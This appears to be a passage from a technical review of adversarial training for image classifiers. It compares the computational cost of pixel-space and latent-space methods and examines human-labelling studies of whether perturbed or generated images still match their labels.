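The means combine old models with new ones. On CIFAR-10, robust models published in 2020 averaged 84.56% clean accuracy, compared with 93.16% for those published in 2023. The ten most robust models average 93.65%, about two points below the nominal accuracies of 95% to 96% that Bunzel uses for WideResNets. Some of these robust models were trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images that were not used to train the nominal networks, so the two-point gap understates how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy. Measuring that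 reduction would require nominal training on the same images.

For choosing a baseline, total accuracy matters more than where it came from. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Yüksel and colleagues, latent training was 10.3 points more accurate than pixel-space training on clean images. Its lead over the 2026 vision transformer would be only about 1.5 points. The second comparison is unfair to latent training, which used a smaller network and no synthetic images beyond its variations. But it shows that the accuracy of a pixel-space baseline from before about 2021 is well below what a team with enough computation can now reach.

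### The cost of searching a latent space

Latent methods require training a generator, finding the latent code of each photograph, and running the generator during training, none of which simple pixel-space training needs. Training the generator adds little computation if a suitable one already exists, as it did for the face images used by Gowal and colleagues.

Finding the codes takes a lot of computation when the generator has no encoder. The published implementation of AdvMix takes 2,000 gradient steps per photograph and decodes two images at each step, which comes to about 8,000 passes through the decoder, counting forward and backward passes separately. The codes can be reused for every classifier and every label, so this computation matters less for a large project than for a single classifier. A normalizing flow avoids the problem because it encodes an image exactly in one pass.

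The third cost recurs in every epoch, because each search step also runs through the decoder. The counting rules of Bartoldson and colleagues give these rough estimates for one training image, based on the settings described earlier:

| Method | Passes through the classifier | Passes through the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal training | 3 | 0 |
| Pixel-space training, ten steps | 23 | 0 |
| RandMix | 3 | 1 |
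| Adversarial flow variations, three steps | 9 | 8 |
| AdvMix, seven steps from each of five starts | 78 | 75 |

The total depends on how large the generator is compared with the classifier. With StyleGAN and a five-layer classifier, one pass through the generator could plausibly take as much computation as ten through the classifier. In that case, AdvMix takes the equivalent of 828 classifier passes per image, 36 times as much computation as ten-step pixel-space training. The flow method takes about four times as much as pixel-space training, and RandMix takes about half as much as pixel-space training. If a pass through each network takes the same amount of computation, AdvMix still takes almost seven times as much as pixel-space training, but the flow method takes less. Latent search therefore seems to compare better with pixel-space training when the classifier is large than with the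 small classifiers in the AdvMix experiments.

Over the 20 epochs that Gowal and colleagues used for faces, AdvMix makes about 1,500 passes through the decoder for each photograph. Finding the photograph's code took roughly five times as many passes.

Random variations also don't depend on the classifier, so one can generate them before training, store them and use them for any number of classifiers. AdvMix, like PGD, has to search again whenever the weights change.

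Pixel-space adversarial training was once simpler than latent methods because it needed no generator, but the strongest networks now train on generated images. The largest run of Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million images from three generators, each taking 18 or 20 denoising steps per image, for a total of 5.8 billion steps. Their estimate of 10^21 operations covers training the classifier but not generating the images. These images can also be reused.

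Gowal and colleagues and Yüksel and colleagues each trained their methods for the same number of epochs, without equalizing computation. An epoch of AdvMix can take dozens of times as much computation as an epoch of pixel-space training, so their results can't establish which method is more accurate for a given amount of computation.

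## What people see in the varied images

Searching longer, or against a stronger network, finds images that are harder to classify, but these are useful only if they still match their labels. Pixel-space training relies on the change being too small to alter the label, and AdvMix relies on fine styles being irrelevant to it. Asking people what the varied images show tests either assumption directly.

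### Attacked photographs from CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images, in batches of 100 over several days, and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then labelled the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

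The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this figure, which is close to the 90% plateau that the scaling formula predicts.

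However, the attack did not cause all of those human errors. The raters were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. Their accuracy on the originals was therefore 85% to 89%, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points, which means they also misread 300 to 400 of the unattacked photographs. The attack therefore accounts for only about six of the 9.5 points of error. CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 pixels wide, and these 2,629 include about 630 that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

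Bartoldson and colleagues also counted invalid images. They called an image valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most raters gave the same wrong answer, because the perturbation had added features of another class, such as a bird or a deer. The others showed no clear object. The rule doesn't account for how people classified the original images, so the 727 probably include some photographs that nobody could have identified even before they were perturbed.

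With 10,000 test images, the choice of images adds only about 0.3 points of uncertainty to the 7.3%. The choice of raters matters much more, since all three came from one research group and already knew the dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledged this limit and put some of the images in an online quiz to collect more answers. The count also leaves out any of the other 7,371 images that no longer fit their original label but still received it from the network.

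### Why attacks on robust networks mislead people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested 119 online workers on larger photographs (224 by 224 pixels). The researchers had perturbed the photographs by running PGD, with an ℓ2 limit, against networks with and without adversarial training. Workers saw each image for a fifth of a second, then picked one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

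At a limit of 30, perturbations made against an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers. Perturbations of the same size against a normally trained network had almost no effect. When the attack targeted a specific wrong category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

The likely reason is that a nominal network reacts to faint speckle, which people ignore. Most speckle has little effect on a robust network, so an attack on it has to add something like fur or a beak, which people also respond to. If so, benchmarks will contain more invalid images as networks become more robust. The 7.3% comes from attacks on one very robust network, and attacks on a network from 2017 would probably produce fewer invalid images.

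A limit of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but it is large compared with the usual ℓ∞ ball. An image of this size has 150,528 values, so the longest perturbation in a ball of radius 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of

√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2

The 90% result is for changes about two and a half times as long, equivalent to moving every value by 20 brightness levels. Smaller changes had weaker effects, with targeted perturbations passing the researchers' 10% threshold at a length of 9. Gaziv and colleagues judged ℓ∞ perturbations only by eye and found their effects comparable. The study is good evidence that attacks on robust networks mislead people, but it doesn't give the share of invalid images in the standard ball for large photographs.

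### Digits altered to change their label

Tramèr and colleagues tried to change the label people would give an image, without attacking any classifier. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program found the training digit of another class that was closest to it after small rotations and shifts, and used that digit as a guide for altering the image within the ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the raters chose the same new one.

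At ε = 0.3, the radius that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST, the program changed the label of 21% of the digits and the researcher changed 26%. At ε = 0.4, the program changed 37% and the researcher 88%. None of the unmodified digits changed label. The gap at 0.4 means the program missed most of the possible label changes, so its percentages are lower bounds.

These results are compatible with the much lower rate on CIFAR-10. The studies used different images and radii, and they measured different things. Tramèr and colleagues measured whether the ball contains any label-changing image, while Bartoldson and colleagues measured how often an attack on a particular network produces one.

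### Images from a generator

Latent variations can change an image much more than a pixel attack does, so their labels need checking even more. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) searched the latent space of AC-GAN, which generates an image for a requested label, and had five online workers check each resulting image. The workers labelled the image or marked it "N/A", and the majority answer counted. On ordinary MNIST digits, this procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.

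Poursaeed and colleagues ran a similar check on 4,800 images from their StyleGAN search, with three workers per image. Half came from changes to the styles and half from changes to the noise inputs. The table gives the share of images whose majority answer matched the intended label:

| Study | Images | Network under attack | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | MNIST | two networks with proofs of robustness | 86.6% and 88.8% |
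| Song and colleagues | MNIST | adversarially trained | 85.2% |
| Song and colleagues | SVHN | adversarially trained | 84.2% |
| Song and colleagues | CelebA, male or female | adversarially trained | 91.1% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | LSUN, style changes | scene and object classifiers | 98.7% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | LSUN, noise changes | scene and object classifiers | 99.7% |

The search itself causes part of the problem in the first four rows. It looks for images on which the classifier and the label disagree, so it finds the generator's mistakes as well as the classifier's. Suppose 10 of 1,000 generated digits show the wrong digit. A classifier that reads 98% of digits correctly makes about 20 mistakes on the other 990, so about a third of the disagreements come from the generator's errors. A classifier that is 99.5% accurate makes only about five mistakes, and the generator's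 share rises to about two thirds.

Song and colleagues tried to prevent this by also requiring AC-GAN's classifier to agree with the label, but about one image in seven still failed on MNIST. That may help explain why training on AC-GAN images lowered clean accuracy in Poursaeed and colleagues' experiments. A related worry is that a GAN fine-tuned to fool a classifier may start drawing the target class. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) fine-tuned a GAN in this way and used online workers to check whether that had happened.

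The StyleGAN search did much better, probably because it allowed only small changes to the styles. The labels were also easier to preserve, because a small change seldom turns a kitchen into a bedroom, while one stroke can turn a digit into another.

Gowal and colleagues inspected examples of AdvMix's images themselves and judged them to be plausible variants, but did not have human raters check them. The nearest substitute is the 98.7% for style changes on LSUN, but AdvMix replaces a face's fine styles completely, and a style change can remove a faint smile more easily than it can make a kitchen unrecognizable.

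### Small steps in latent space

Limiting the size of a latent change does not guarantee that the image keeps its label. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *SCA* that even small latent changes can alter an image significantly, and that norm limits struggle to control this. In one of their examples, taken from an earlier attack that used a diffusion model, the original photograph shows a woman sitting in a sled with a man beside her, and in the altered version the woman is gone. They picked such examples to illustrate failures of earlier methods, so the examples don't indicate how often this happens.

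Equal steps in a latent space can have very unequal effects. If one latent number controls the curve of the mouth and another controls the colour of the background, changing the first by 0.05 might remove a faint smile, while changing the second by 2 would leave the smile intact. Measuring the change in pixels wouldn't solve this problem, because a mouth covers far fewer pixels than a background.

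To preserve meaning, Pan and colleagues instead have an AI model write a detailed description of the original image, which guides the diffusion model as it produces the altered one. This is a reasonable precaution, but researchers still have to check whether the label fits the finished image. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) offers them a toolbox for asking people such questions, and cites the rapid progress of AI image generation as a reason it is needed.

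### How wrong labels affect training

Searching for the highest loss makes wrong labels more common in training. If 1% of random fine styles remove a smile, RandMix trains on a wrong label 1% of the time, while AdvMix's five draws include such a style about 5% of the time.

AdvMix is also likely to select the mislabelled image. If the classifier correctly gives "not smiling" a probability of 95%, its loss on the label "smiling" is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. If it is equally confident in the label "smiling" for a version that still shows a smile, its loss is about 0.05. As the classifier improves, the search selects mislabelled images more reliably.

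AdvMix still improved clean accuracy on all four facial attributes, so wrong labels can't have been common enough to cancel its benefits, though they may have made the improvement smaller.

Pixel-space training has the same weakness. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse that could be either a horse or a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. They suggest removing such images from training but did not measure how common the images are. Wrong labels could therefore cause some of the loss in clean accuracy from pixel-space training, especially at large ε.

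### How wrong labels affect measured robustness

Wrong test labels can raise or lower measured robust accuracy. A classifier that labels an invalid image as people would is marked wrong, so its score is too low. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, the robust accuracy of the network they tested rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%. But they removed only images that the network had misclassified, which can only raise its score. If a tenth of the 7,371 images it classified correctly were also invalid, removing those too would bring its robust accuracy to 77.7%.

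The score is too high when a classifier keeps the original label for an altered image that people now see as something else. An MNIST network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand. Their program also altered digits at ε = 0.3. On the ones that people then labeled differently, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that radius never did.

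Both errors could affect the latent test that Gowal and colleagues ran, which counts a photograph as misclassified if any variation from ten random starts fools the classifier. Under this test, accuracy on smiles was 18.60% for nominal training and 74.55% for AdvMix. If 1% of random styles remove a smile, ten draws include at least one such style for 9.6% of smiling faces. Some of AdvMix's remaining errors may therefore be correct answers. The AdvMix classifier may also have learned to answer "smiling" after the smile has gone, which would inflate its score.

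Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole 56-point gap between the two methods, but they make both scores uncertain. A fairly small human study would reduce that uncertainty. If people checked 500 randomly chosen variations found by the search and found that 5% had wrong labels, the standard error of that estimate would be about one percentage point. Each network would need its own sample, because the search finds different images for each.
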